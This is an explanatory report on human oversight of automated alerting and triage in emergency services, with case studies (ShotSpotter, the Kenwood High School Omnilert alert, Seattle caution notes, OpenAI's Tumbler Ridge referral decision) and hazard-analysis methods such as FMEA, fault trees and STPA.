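The time a supervisor can give each person depends partly on how many people they oversee. In *Interview with Dena Trujillo (Crisis Text Line)* (Edwards, 2023), Trujillo, the service's chief executive, said that one clinician oversees 20 volunteers. She said this works because the service uses text, which also lets clinicians give feedback during a conversation, and volunteers can "raise their hand" for help. If a clinician divided their time equally, each volunteer would get three minutes per hour.

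Most conversations need far less than that, but the urgent ones need much more. Suppose the 20 volunteers each finish one conversation an hour and 3% involve imminent risk, the share that Crisis Text Line has reported. The supervisor then gets one such case every 100 minutes on average. If these cases average 30 minutes of undivided attention each, the queueing formula for a single counsellor gives an average wait for the supervisor of about 13 minutes. If demand doubles, the wait rises to 45 minutes.

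A real supervisor can follow several text conversations at once, so actual waits are probably much shorter. But each case then gets less attention, which makes it tempting to rely on the volunteer's view. Busy supervisors can therefore add delay, agree too readily, or both.

Unclear responsibility can make two checks worse than one. A reviewer who knows a supervisor will look at the case may take less care, while the supervisor assumes the reviewer has been thorough. If the reviewer passes 20% of the 90 false flags instead of 10%, 18 reach the supervisor. If the supervisor then passes 70% of those, about 13 remain, compared with 9 after a single careful reviewer.

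The risk of blame also pushes supervisors towards accepting the system's score. A supervisor who wrongly overrules a high score has made a visible personal decision, whereas one who follows a wrong score can blame the software. Agreeing is also quicker where a rule requires written reasons only for disagreement.

### Evidence from hospitals and breast screening

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check some medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 received an independent one. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

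Among doses that required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), though a moderate benefit remains possible. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may have taken more care over a check they thought necessary, but the study was observational, and those doses or nurses could have differed in other ways. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well independent checking works.

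Evidence from breast screening is more encouraging, and it shows that the rule for combining two opinions matters. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled studies comparing this with a single reader. Pairs of radiologists found more cancers than single readers. They also recalled more women for further tests overall, but recalled fewer than single readers did in programmes that sent disagreements to arbitration.

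The invented service shows why. Suppose again that each person independently passes 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, and that any third person called in is equally accurate:

| Rule for sending help | Real emergencies that get help | False alarms that get a response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both people must approve | 65 | 1 |
| Either person can approve | 79 | 17 |
| A third person settles disagreements | 78 | 3 |

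Arbitration keeps nearly all the real emergencies and adds only two false alarms compared with joint approval. The third person would have to review about 31 of the 170 flags. That is practical for mammograms, which can wait a few hours, but harder on a night shift with one supervisor. The figures also assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. With the mix of easy and hard false flags described earlier, they would more often make the same mistakes. About 5 false alarms would then get through joint approval instead of 1, and about 8 through arbitration instead of 3. If either person could approve a flag alone, the number would fall from 17 to about 13.

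There is little direct evidence about authorisation in emergency services. The child-protection teams that Grimon and Mills studied included a supervisor, but the trial did not compare teams with individuals. In Sweden, dispatchers were supposed to discuss each choice with the nurses who took the calls, yet they left most of the tool's mistakes uncorrected.

### Can human oversight protect a faulty tool?

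Weak oversight may also make a bad tool easier to adopt. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the promise of human oversight then creates a false sense of security, makes faulty algorithms seem legitimate, and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto the person who approved the decision.

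Part of Green's case is that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adopting the tool.

The strongest evidence that people can oversee algorithms comes from child protection. Allegheny's workers did not rely on the displayed score alone, and the teams in Grimon and Mills' trial benefited from scores without always following them. These results suggest that experienced staff with time and their own evidence can add something to the score, although neither study shows that a supervisor's approval was the reason for the results.

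Allegheny also supports Green's other claim. Good staff may have made the fault behind the wrong scores harder to notice by compensating for many of them. A service that measured only final decisions could have concluded that the tool was working.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a human can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as slowing a process down, giving an affected person someone to talk to, or taking responsibility for the outcome. A supervisor who rarely catches a wrong score might still be worth having for these reasons. But this supports Green's argument as much as it weakens it, because a service that keeps a supervisor for accountability shouldn't advertise them as protection against errors.

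Public review before adoption can't replace judgement in individual cases either, because even a well-tested tool will sometimes give a wrong score, and someone will have to decide whether to send help. Green's most useful demand for an emergency service is therefore the narrower one, that before it relies on supervisors to catch errors, it should have evidence that they do.

### OpenAI's decision before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

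On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its rules on violence but had not told the police. OpenAI is not an emergency service, but its process was similar in that software flagged an account and people at the company had to approve any referral to the police.

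OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's fullest explanation in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to law enforcement. Based on what they could see, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives the threshold for referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI also told the outlet that it tries not to over-enforce these policies because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

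The decision apparently took time. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the posts described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

Lawsuits by victims and their families describe the process very differently. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the team's head took part in the decision.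 He also denied that public relations influenced such decisions and said that the investigators report to him.

If the allegation is true, the front-line reviewers were right and the authorisation step failed to pass on a real emergency. If OpenAI's account is true, the case did not meet the threshold the reviewers applied, and that threshold may have been the problem. These failures would need different remedies. In the coverage available by early December 2026, no court or official inquiry had settled which account was true.

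What OpenAI says it reviewed did not include several facts that now make the danger look obvious. The company found a second account only after the shooter's name became public, although it had a system for detecting banned users who return. CityNews also reported violent posts on other websites and a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. According to Castanet, police had visited her home several times over mental health concerns. A referral might have let the police connect the chats with those visits, but nobody can know whether they would then have prevented an attack eight months later.

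In hindsight, it is also easy to forget the other people OpenAI's system flagged. Suppose that one flagged user in 1,000 would go on to attack someone, and that reviewers refer 90% of those users and 1% of the rest to the police. About 11 of every 12 referrals would then concern someone who was not going to attack anyone. That might still be acceptable if the police respond with a careful conversation, but much less so if they arrive expecting a gunman. OpenAI's worry about over-reporting was therefore reasonable, even if it set the wrong threshold for referral.

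OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referring accounts. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that the criteria account for users who may be dangerous even if they don't discuss a target, means and timing. She said the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. This suggests that the old rules required details that a dangerous person might never type. But OpenAI judged this case after the attack, and O'Leary's letter doesn't include how many other accounts the company would refer under the new rules or how many of those referrals would be unnecessary.

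The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. DW quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The apology doesn't show whether anyone overruled the investigators.

Official inquiries may eventually do so. A coroner's inquest had been called by May 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options after deadly mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI went to court in October to contest an order to hand over documents.

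On 3 December, a US judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should help outsiders judge whether the conversations met OpenAI's threshold in June 2025, provided they separate what the reviewers could read then from anything the shooter wrote later. Finding out who made the final decision, and on what advice, will require internal records or testimony.

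## What responders are told, and why a correction may not reach them

When someone asks for an emergency response, the case passes from the service that assessed it to a dispatcher, who turns the request into a short message. Responders plan their arrival around that message. They usually haven't seen the image, heard the call or read the conversation behind it, so they can't tell how much doubt the message leaves out.

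### How a possible threat becomes a definite one

American dispatchers enter what they know into a computer system that sends it to screens in the crews' vehicles, and they give updates by radio. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 25 ambulance clinicians, describes how crews use these details to form a first picture of the scene while driving there. At that point, they have no evidence of their own to compare it with.

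Gunshot detection is a good example of how the wording hardens on the way. ShotSpotter, a system sold by the Californian company SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to pick up possible gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) traces an alert from the microphone to the patrol car:

1. Several sensors pick up a bang, and an algorithm flags it as a possible gunshot and calculates where it came from.
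2. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire.
3. A police analyst reports the alert to the city's emergency centre.
4. The centre sends officers, with the priority of "in progress crimes involving the use of a firearm".

After the second step, people know at most that a sound was probably a gunshot. By the fourth step, it is being treated as a crime in progress, although nobody has established that there was a crime or that the shooter is still there. The inspector general points out that whether the shooter is still there depends partly on how long the earlier steps took. The location can also change or pick up errors as it passes between the company, the police and the emergency centre.

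An error can spread through this sequence without anyone being careless. A dispatch message must be short, and officers who arrive unprepared for a real gunman could die. So each person has a good reason to choose the more serious wording, but the next person doesn't know that they did.

### Taylor's experiment with dispatch messages

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver and a former police officer, tested how much one detail in the message matters. The university's press release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), describes a randomized experiment with more than 300 serving officers. Each carried a laser gun, listened to a recorded dispatch call about a possible trespasser, and then faced a video of a man who matched the description. The man quickly pulled a mobile phone from his pocket. The groups differed in the update they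 heard after the first call:

| Update | Officers who shot the man |
| --- | --- |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |
| No update | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 100 officers, and the percentages have margins of error of 5 to 10 points. The differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief and overlook what doesn't. He also argues that officers don't simply protect themselves whenever they are unsure. If they did, the update about a phone should have made little difference, but it cut the share who fired from 28% to 6%. The officers used the information they had and did well when it was correct.

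The 62% comes from a scene that gave officers almost no time, so it doesn't estimate what happens on real calls, where they can sometimes keep their distance, take cover or talk. The man was also unarmed in all three groups, so these figures don't show how many officers a correct warning about a gun might save. Frayne and Clawson (2023), in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, an advice column in a dispatch journal, point to a different study as support for routinely passing on information about weapons. That study also concerned race, so it can't simply count as a replication of Taylor's. The two positions are compatible, because accurate warnings can be valuable even if wrong ones can be dangerous.

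No group was told that the man had a gun and then told that he did not, so the 6% applies only to officers whose sole update was accurate. If Taylor is right that people cling to their first interpretation, a correction might undo only part of the original message's effect.

### How often gunshot alerts lead to evidence of a crime

Given Taylor's results, it matters how often automated gunfire alerts are right. Auditors in several cities have compared the alerts with what police found on arrival.

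Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The inspector general found that 4,556 of them, or 9.1%, led to evidence of a gun-related crime. Among alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%. Some alerts may have been duplicates, but excluding every record marked as one would still leave the overall share below 11%. Officers documented stopping someone after 1,056 alerts and recovered a gun in 152 of those cases.

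The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight of Its Agreement with ShotSpotter* (2024) found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings during the eight months it reviewed in 2022 and 2023. In Detroit, a study still under peer review found that guns were recovered in a similar share of alerts. *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) also reports that only two alerts led to an arrest. Some arrests may be missing from the data, because two is very few compared with the 798 alerts in which a gun was recovered.

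| City and period | Alerts | What the researchers or auditors counted | Share of alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | Evidence of a gun-related crime | 9.1% |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | Confirmed shooting | 13% |
| Detroit, February 2018 to November 2022 | 5,853 | At least one gun recovered | 13.6% |

The New York auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 responding to alerts they could not confirm. That is about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer went to each alert.

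### What defenders of the alerts answer

An alert can be correct even if officers find no evidence of a shooting, because a gunman can leave before police arrive and spent cartridges are easy to miss. The New York police told the auditors that later investigation might confirm more of the alerts, but the department doesn't collect the data that would show how many. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, found that 47 had another cause such as firecrackers, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. The share that were gunfire could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

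SoundThinking's own accuracy figure is higher still, at 97.69% for 2019 to 2021. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which the company commissioned from Edgeworth Economics, confirmed it. That figure fits the cities' findings only if nearly all the undecided alerts were real shots or the calculation doesn't count them as errors.

New York's contract shows how a performance measure can leave false alarms out. It required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

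Performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings dismissed as something else)

A false alarm counts as an alert sent, so it raises ShotSpotter's score. In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts, missed 18 confirmed shootings and dismissed 2 more. Its score was therefore 102 out of 122, or 84%. Another 100 false alarms would have raised it to 91%, enough to meet the target. The score also counts alerts that police never confirmed as shootings. If police confirmed 20% of the 102 alerts, the highest monthly rate in the audit, then ShotSpotter detected only about half of the confirmed shootings.

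Defenders also argue that the system shouldn't be judged by whether police find evidence of a crime, an objection the company made to the New York audit, according to Smart Cities Dive. One city's audit, *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), lists other aims, including finding victims quickly and approaching the scene safely. In Pittsburgh, where fewer than 1% of alerts led to arrests, a city spokesperson told TribLive that the system helps medical staff reach the wounded. Detroit's police chief says the alerts help his officers solve crimes.

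A system that listens for gunfire could find victims whom nobody reports. Earlier research cited in the Chicago report found that only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. Speed is another advantage. New York police reached ShotSpotter alerts in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about outdoor gunfire. That difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is smaller than the roughly five minutes that supporters had publicly claimed.

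Even when the microphones correctly detect gunfire, the alert can mislead the officers who respond. If the shooter has run away, the label "in progress" is wrong by the time officers arrive, and the people they meet there are probably neighbours or passers-by. A city could reasonably decide that the alerts are worth having and still describe them to officers as "probable gunfire, nobody seen".

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now revising its plans to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

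### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

In Chicago, a reviewer has to approve an alert before police see it. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert software, which searches camera images for guns and alerts reviewers and other staff at the same time. Trained safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and only they are supposed to bring in the police. Principals and other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness".

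On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was sitting outside the building with teammates. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
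| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours are over, the officer calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". |

Allen told the television station WMAR that about eight police cars pulled up and the officers got out with guns pointed at him. They ordered Allen, who was unarmed, to his knees and handcuffed him.

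The software had reported an object that looked like a firearm and needed review. Nineteen minutes later, officers were looking for a person with a weapon. By then, the message left out that a camera system was the only source, that someone was supposed to check the alert, and that three people already had. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert had produced thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. An alert was therefore weak evidence of a gun even before the review, but the officers who drew their weapons had no obvious way to know that.

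### Why the principal did not see the cancellation

Staff cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it. Part of the police department knew about the cancellation, because a police facilitator had helped with it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, 10 of them from the county police. The precinct still sent officers, because it got its report by telephone from a colleague.

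According to the Banner's account of the inspector general's findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, someone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to contact safety staff but did not notice the cancellation until after police had said that the school grounds were clear.

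The layout of the message therefore made the cancellation easy to miss for the people most likely to act on the alert. Missing it did no harm if the reader had ignored the alert, but a reader who took the alert seriously would want a closer look at the supposed gun, which could hide the message that there was no gun.

The school system and the inspector general emphasize different causes. School officials first said that Omnilert had worked as intended, and later announced retraining and reminders about the correct procedure. They say the principal should have contacted the central safety office. The inspector general also recommended training, but questioned the number of people who receive alerts and wanted everyone to see them in the same format. Investigators could not verify that earlier training had taken place because the school system had no attendance records. More training might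 have led the principal to wait for the safety office, but it would not have made the cancellation easier to see.

Accounts also differ on what triggered the alert. A spokesperson for Omnilert blamed the lighting on the Doritos bag and other features of the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and movement of Allen's hand, with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert reportedly expressed regret for the incident, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*. The same entry refers to another false Omnilert alert the following month at the county's Parkville High School, after which staff moved students.

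Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, partly because it detects objects and doesn't take race into account. But such software can still produce more false alerts about one group than another, and only a comparison of error rates would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which a finding about the software can't settle.

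### Why corrections fall behind alerts

People can pass on an alert by text, phone or radio. A correction usually goes back through the original system to the original recipients, so it can miss anyone who heard the alert second-hand. At 7:06 the Kenwood cancellation had to reach 15 people. By 7:23 it also had to reach everyone at the precinct and in the police cars who had heard about the weapon from someone else. According to WMAR, the inspector general warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

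People also have more reason to pass on an alert than a correction. A principal who doesn't report a real gun could be responsible for deaths, and can expect the police to check whether an alarm is real. So someone who has seen the alert but is unsure whether anyone has dealt with it will tend to call the police.

Sending a cancellation doesn't prove that anyone has read it. Suppose that 15 people receive an alert and each has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With 5 recipients, it is 23%. In practice, the misses would not be independent, because a phone screen that hides the message from one person can hide it from others.

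Most people who miss a cancellation do nothing, so the gap can go unnoticed for years. If the service cancels 3,000 alerts, these assumptions give 2,250 missed cancellations. If only one in 1,000 of those leads to a call to the police, armed police will respond to about two alerts that staff had already cancelled. A manager who looked at the first 1,000 alerts might easily have found no harm.

Responders on the road are harder to reach than a principal with a phone. Hou and colleagues describe how busy ambulance crews can miss radio messages, and how crowded channels and vehicle screens that are hard to use in a changing scene interfere with updates. They also cite a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still completed well-practised checklists, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A correction that arrives in the last minute of a drive competes for the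 crew's attention with everything else they are doing. Two responders can then act on different versions of the same event, and may not realize it until their actions conflict.

### The caution note on William Yurek's address

Corrections can fail in the same way without a software prediction. William Yurek had a heart attack at his Seattle town house in November 2021, and his 13-year-old son called 911. Seattle Fire Department medics arrived about six minutes later, according to the family's lawsuit, reported by Macie Goldfarb of CNN. They waited outside because a caution note on the address called for a police escort.

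The note came from a list of people whom the city considered hostile to police and fire crews. Yurek had lived in the complex for about ten years but had moved into his unit a couple of years before he died. His family said the note was about the unit's previous tenant, according to Lauren Girgis of The Seattle Times.

As Yurek got worse, his son called again and was told that help was on the way, although the medics were already outside. The Associated Press's *The family of a 48-year-old father* (2023) reports that the medics then decided to go in without the police. They treated Yurek, but he died.

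The family alleged that the medics waited for 13 minutes. CNN instead reported that the son made both calls within 13 minutes, which would mean the medics had waited no more than about 7 minutes by the second call. The family's lawyer, Mark Lindquist, said a doctor estimated that Yurek would have had a 25% chance of survival without the delay. So even on the family's evidence, he would probably have died anyway, but the delay may have deprived him of a real chance to survive. Seattle settled the case for $1.86 million in 2023, and these claims were never tested at trial.

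A more accurate model would not have helped Yurek, because people wrote the note, kept it and followed it. The note may even have been right about the previous tenant. It became wrong when that tenant moved out, because any danger had come from the tenant, but the note stayed on the dispatch record for the address.

At Kenwood, a false warning of danger brought armed police to a student who needed no responders. In Yurek's case, a false warning had the opposite effect and kept medics away from a patient who needed them immediately. Overrating the danger to the crew had the same result as under-triaging the patient. Warnings can therefore cause harm even when a service considers them harmless because they only make responders more careful.

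The second 911 call could have exposed the problem, as Pamela Hogan's repeat calls might have. The boy could have said who was in the house and that his father was getting worse. But he was told when help would arrive, and that information was already out of date.

### Labels without an expiry date

Even a caution note that was accurate when written becomes less reliable as people move. The table shows how likely a note is to describe the current household if a fixed share of households moves each year. The shares are invented.

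| Age of the note | 5% move each year | 30% move each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 95% | 70% |
| 2 years | 90% | 49% |
| 5 years | 77% | 17% |
| 10 years | 60% | 3% |

A five-year-old note is still a reasonable guide on a street where people rarely move, but it is usually wrong in a building with high turnover. Lindquist likewise argued that notes tied to addresses put renters and people who move often at greater risk. The table also overstates how reliable the notes are, because someone who threatened a crew five years ago may still live there but no longer be a danger.

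Seattle's notes now expire after 365 days unless someone reviews and renews them. The city also says crews must verify notes about violent or threatening behaviour after every call to the address. Under the 365-day rule, the note on Yurek's unit would have come up for review at least once while he lived there, but the reviewer might not have discovered that the tenant had changed.

An old gunshot alert can also affect later encounters, even when nobody writes a note. Chicago's inspector general found 1,366 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any particular alert. In a sample of 72 reports, many mentioned how often alerts occurred in the area. The inspector general concluded that the system had changed how some officers see and treat people in such places. Most of the alerts had produced no evidence of a gun crime, but they still added to the area's reputation.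 A person stopped there has no single alert to dispute, because the officer is relying on the total number of alerts.

The people best placed to correct a label often don't know it exists. Lindquist said in KUOW's *Seattle settles lawsuit over 911 'blacklist'* that neither he nor the family had heard of the list before the lawsuit. Yurek could have told the city in one phone call that the previous tenant had left, but he had no reason to call.

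## How to find failure pathways before an accident

The untracked waits in Seattle, the easily missed cancellation at Kenwood High School and the outdated note on William Yurek's address attracted attention only after something went wrong. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries look for weaknesses like these in advance through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Four methods could help with a triage system: failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees, System-Theoretic Process Analysis and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method.

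A hypothetical crisis line with all five links, from score to dispatch, can illustrate the four methods. Its model scores only opening messages, and its counsellors need a supervisor's approval to request an emergency response.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the steps of a process and the ways each step could go wrong. The team scores every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The scores below are invented:

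| Link | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | The model doesn't flag a texter in danger | 9 | 5 | 8 | 360 |
| Front-line decision | The counsellor doesn't ask about a plan | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Authorisation | The supervisor approves a response nobody needs | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Score | The model flags a texter who isn't in danger | 3 | 9 | 4 | 108 |
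| Dispatch | The dispatcher sends the ambulance to the wrong address | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Queue | The list freezes and a flagged texter stays at the back | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

The team then works on the failures above a cut-off. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 published analyses, three-quarters of which used FMEA. The most common fixed cut-off was 100. With that cut-off, the team at the crisis line would work on false flags and leave out ambulances sent to the wrong address, which are rarer but far more dangerous.

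*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) argues that multiplying these scores to get a risk priority number is mathematically invalid, because the scores are ranks, which give an order but not the distance between one rank and the next. In the paper's study of two hospital teams, an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant at least once a month, and 9 meant once every three to four days. A failure that moves from 5 to 8 becomes about six times as common, and its risk priority number rises by 60%. A failure that moves from 8 to 9 becomes about nine times as common, but its number rises by only 12.5%.

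*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Coaching a patient's breathing when it wasn't needed had a higher risk priority number (400) than overriding a failed dose check (360), even though the override had a higher severity score (9 versus 5). Before the team discussed the scores, its members differed by more than five points on at least one scale for half of the 34 failures.

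Some teams reduce the problem by also acting on every failure above a certain severity, whatever its risk priority number. At the crisis line, a severity cut-off of 8 would put the wrong address and the frozen list back among the failures to act on.

No scoring rule can rank a failure that the team didn't think of. Shebl and colleagues compared two teams' lists of possible failures in the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types that neither team had listed, and 7 of those 9 were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. A crisis line should read its own complaints and incident reports before it fills in the table.

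### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the American Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. An "OR" gate in the tree means that any one of the causes below it is enough, while an "AND" gate means that all of them have to happen. Here is a small tree for the crisis line, with invented probabilities:

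- A texter in danger gets no ambulance in time (OR)
  - Nobody recognizes the danger (AND)
    - The model doesn't flag the texter: 20%
    - The counsellor's questions don't reveal the danger: 25%
  - The supervisor refuses the request: 5%
  - The dispatcher sends the ambulance to the wrong address: 1%

The tree has three minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the outcome. One contains only the supervisor's refusal and another only the wrong address, so no later step can make up for either mistake. The third requires errors by both the model and the counsellor.

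Suppose counsellors always recognize the danger when the model flags it. The chance that nobody recognizes it is then 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. The chance of the bad outcome is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99), or 10.7%. Halving the supervisor's wrong refusals would lower it to 8.3%, while eliminating wrong addresses would lower it only to 9.8%.

The 25% must be measured among texters whom the model missed. If counsellors are reassured by a missing flag and overlook 80% of these texters, the chance of the bad outcome rises to 21%. An AND gate can therefore make the risk look too low, as can two approvals that seem independent but aren't.

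Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that a probability of failure may mean little for software and people, because they don't fail at random. This argument is weaker for a triage model than for ordinary software, because a service can estimate how often its model misses people, but drift can make that estimate out of date.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and Thomas's main complaint about FMEA and fault trees is that they look for failures, although accidents also happen when nothing fails. In one of their examples, sensors on the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. This was normal for such sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

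System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a matter of control. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they get back.
3. List the ways each action could be unsafe.
4. Write scenarios that explain how those unsafe actions could come about.

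A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, and that the system's designers can do something about. The crisis line could start with three of each:

| Losses | Hazards |
| --- | --- |
| L1: Someone dies or is seriously injured. | H1: A texter in danger goes without help for longer than is safe (L1, L3). |
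| L2: Someone suffers trauma, arrest or detention without good reason. | H2: Responders are on their way to someone who doesn't need them (L1, L2, L3). |
| L3: People stop trusting the service and no longer contact it. | H3: Responders have a false picture of the danger at the scene (L1, L2, L3). |

H3 covers both a false report of a weapon and an outdated warning that keeps medics outside. It doesn't matter at this stage whether a model or a person made the mistake.

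The next step is the control structure. It usually takes the form of a diagram, with actions pointing down and information pointing up, but a table also works:

| Controller | Actions | Information it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers | Set the model's threshold and the number of staff | Monthly reports on flagged texters and average waits |
| Model | Flags texters, which moves them up the queue | The opening message |
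| Counsellor | Asks questions and agrees a safety plan with the texter | The texter's messages and the model's label |
| Supervisor | Approves, refuses or withdraws an emergency request | The request form, which includes the label |
| Dispatcher | Sends, updates or recalls responders | The supervisor's report, then radio messages from the crew |

The table shows several gaps. The model receives nothing after the opening message, managers get no report on unflagged texters who turned out to be in danger, and the counsellor, who knows most about the texter, has no direct contact with the dispatcher.

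It isn't always obvious who controls whom. The supervisor can ask for responders but can't order the dispatcher to send them, so the approved request is arguably information rather than an action. Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that confusing the two rarely changes the results much, because searching for missing or late information usually reveals the same problem.

### Unsafe actions at the crisis line

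An action can be unsafe in four ways. It can be missing when needed, or taken when it does harm. It can come too early, too late or in the wrong order. If it lasts for some time, it can also stop too soon or continue too long. Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because designers would never have included an action that is unsafe in all circumstances.

| | Model: flags a texter | Supervisor: requests an emergency response | Dispatcher: sends responders and tells them what to expect |
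| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | No flag for a texter in danger when the queue is long (H1) | No request for a texter who is about to attempt suicide (H1) | No ambulance for a texter who has taken an overdose (H1) |
| Given wrongly | A flag for a texter who is safe while others in danger are waiting (H1) | A request for a texter who is safe (H2) | Armed police for a texter who has no weapon (H2, H3) |
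| Too early or too late | A flag that arrives after many others have overtaken the texter (H1) | A request made before anyone has asked whether the texter has a weapon (H3) | A correction sent after officers have left their car (H3) |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | A label that remains after the counsellor has ruled out the danger (H2, H3) | A request withdrawn when the texter sounds calmer but still has the pills (H1) | A weapon warning that stays active after the supervisor has corrected it (H3) |

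Reversing each entry gives a safety requirement. For example, a label must disappear or visibly change once a counsellor has ruled out the danger. These requirements apply even if another safeguard exists, because STPA covers the worst case, in which that safeguard also fails.

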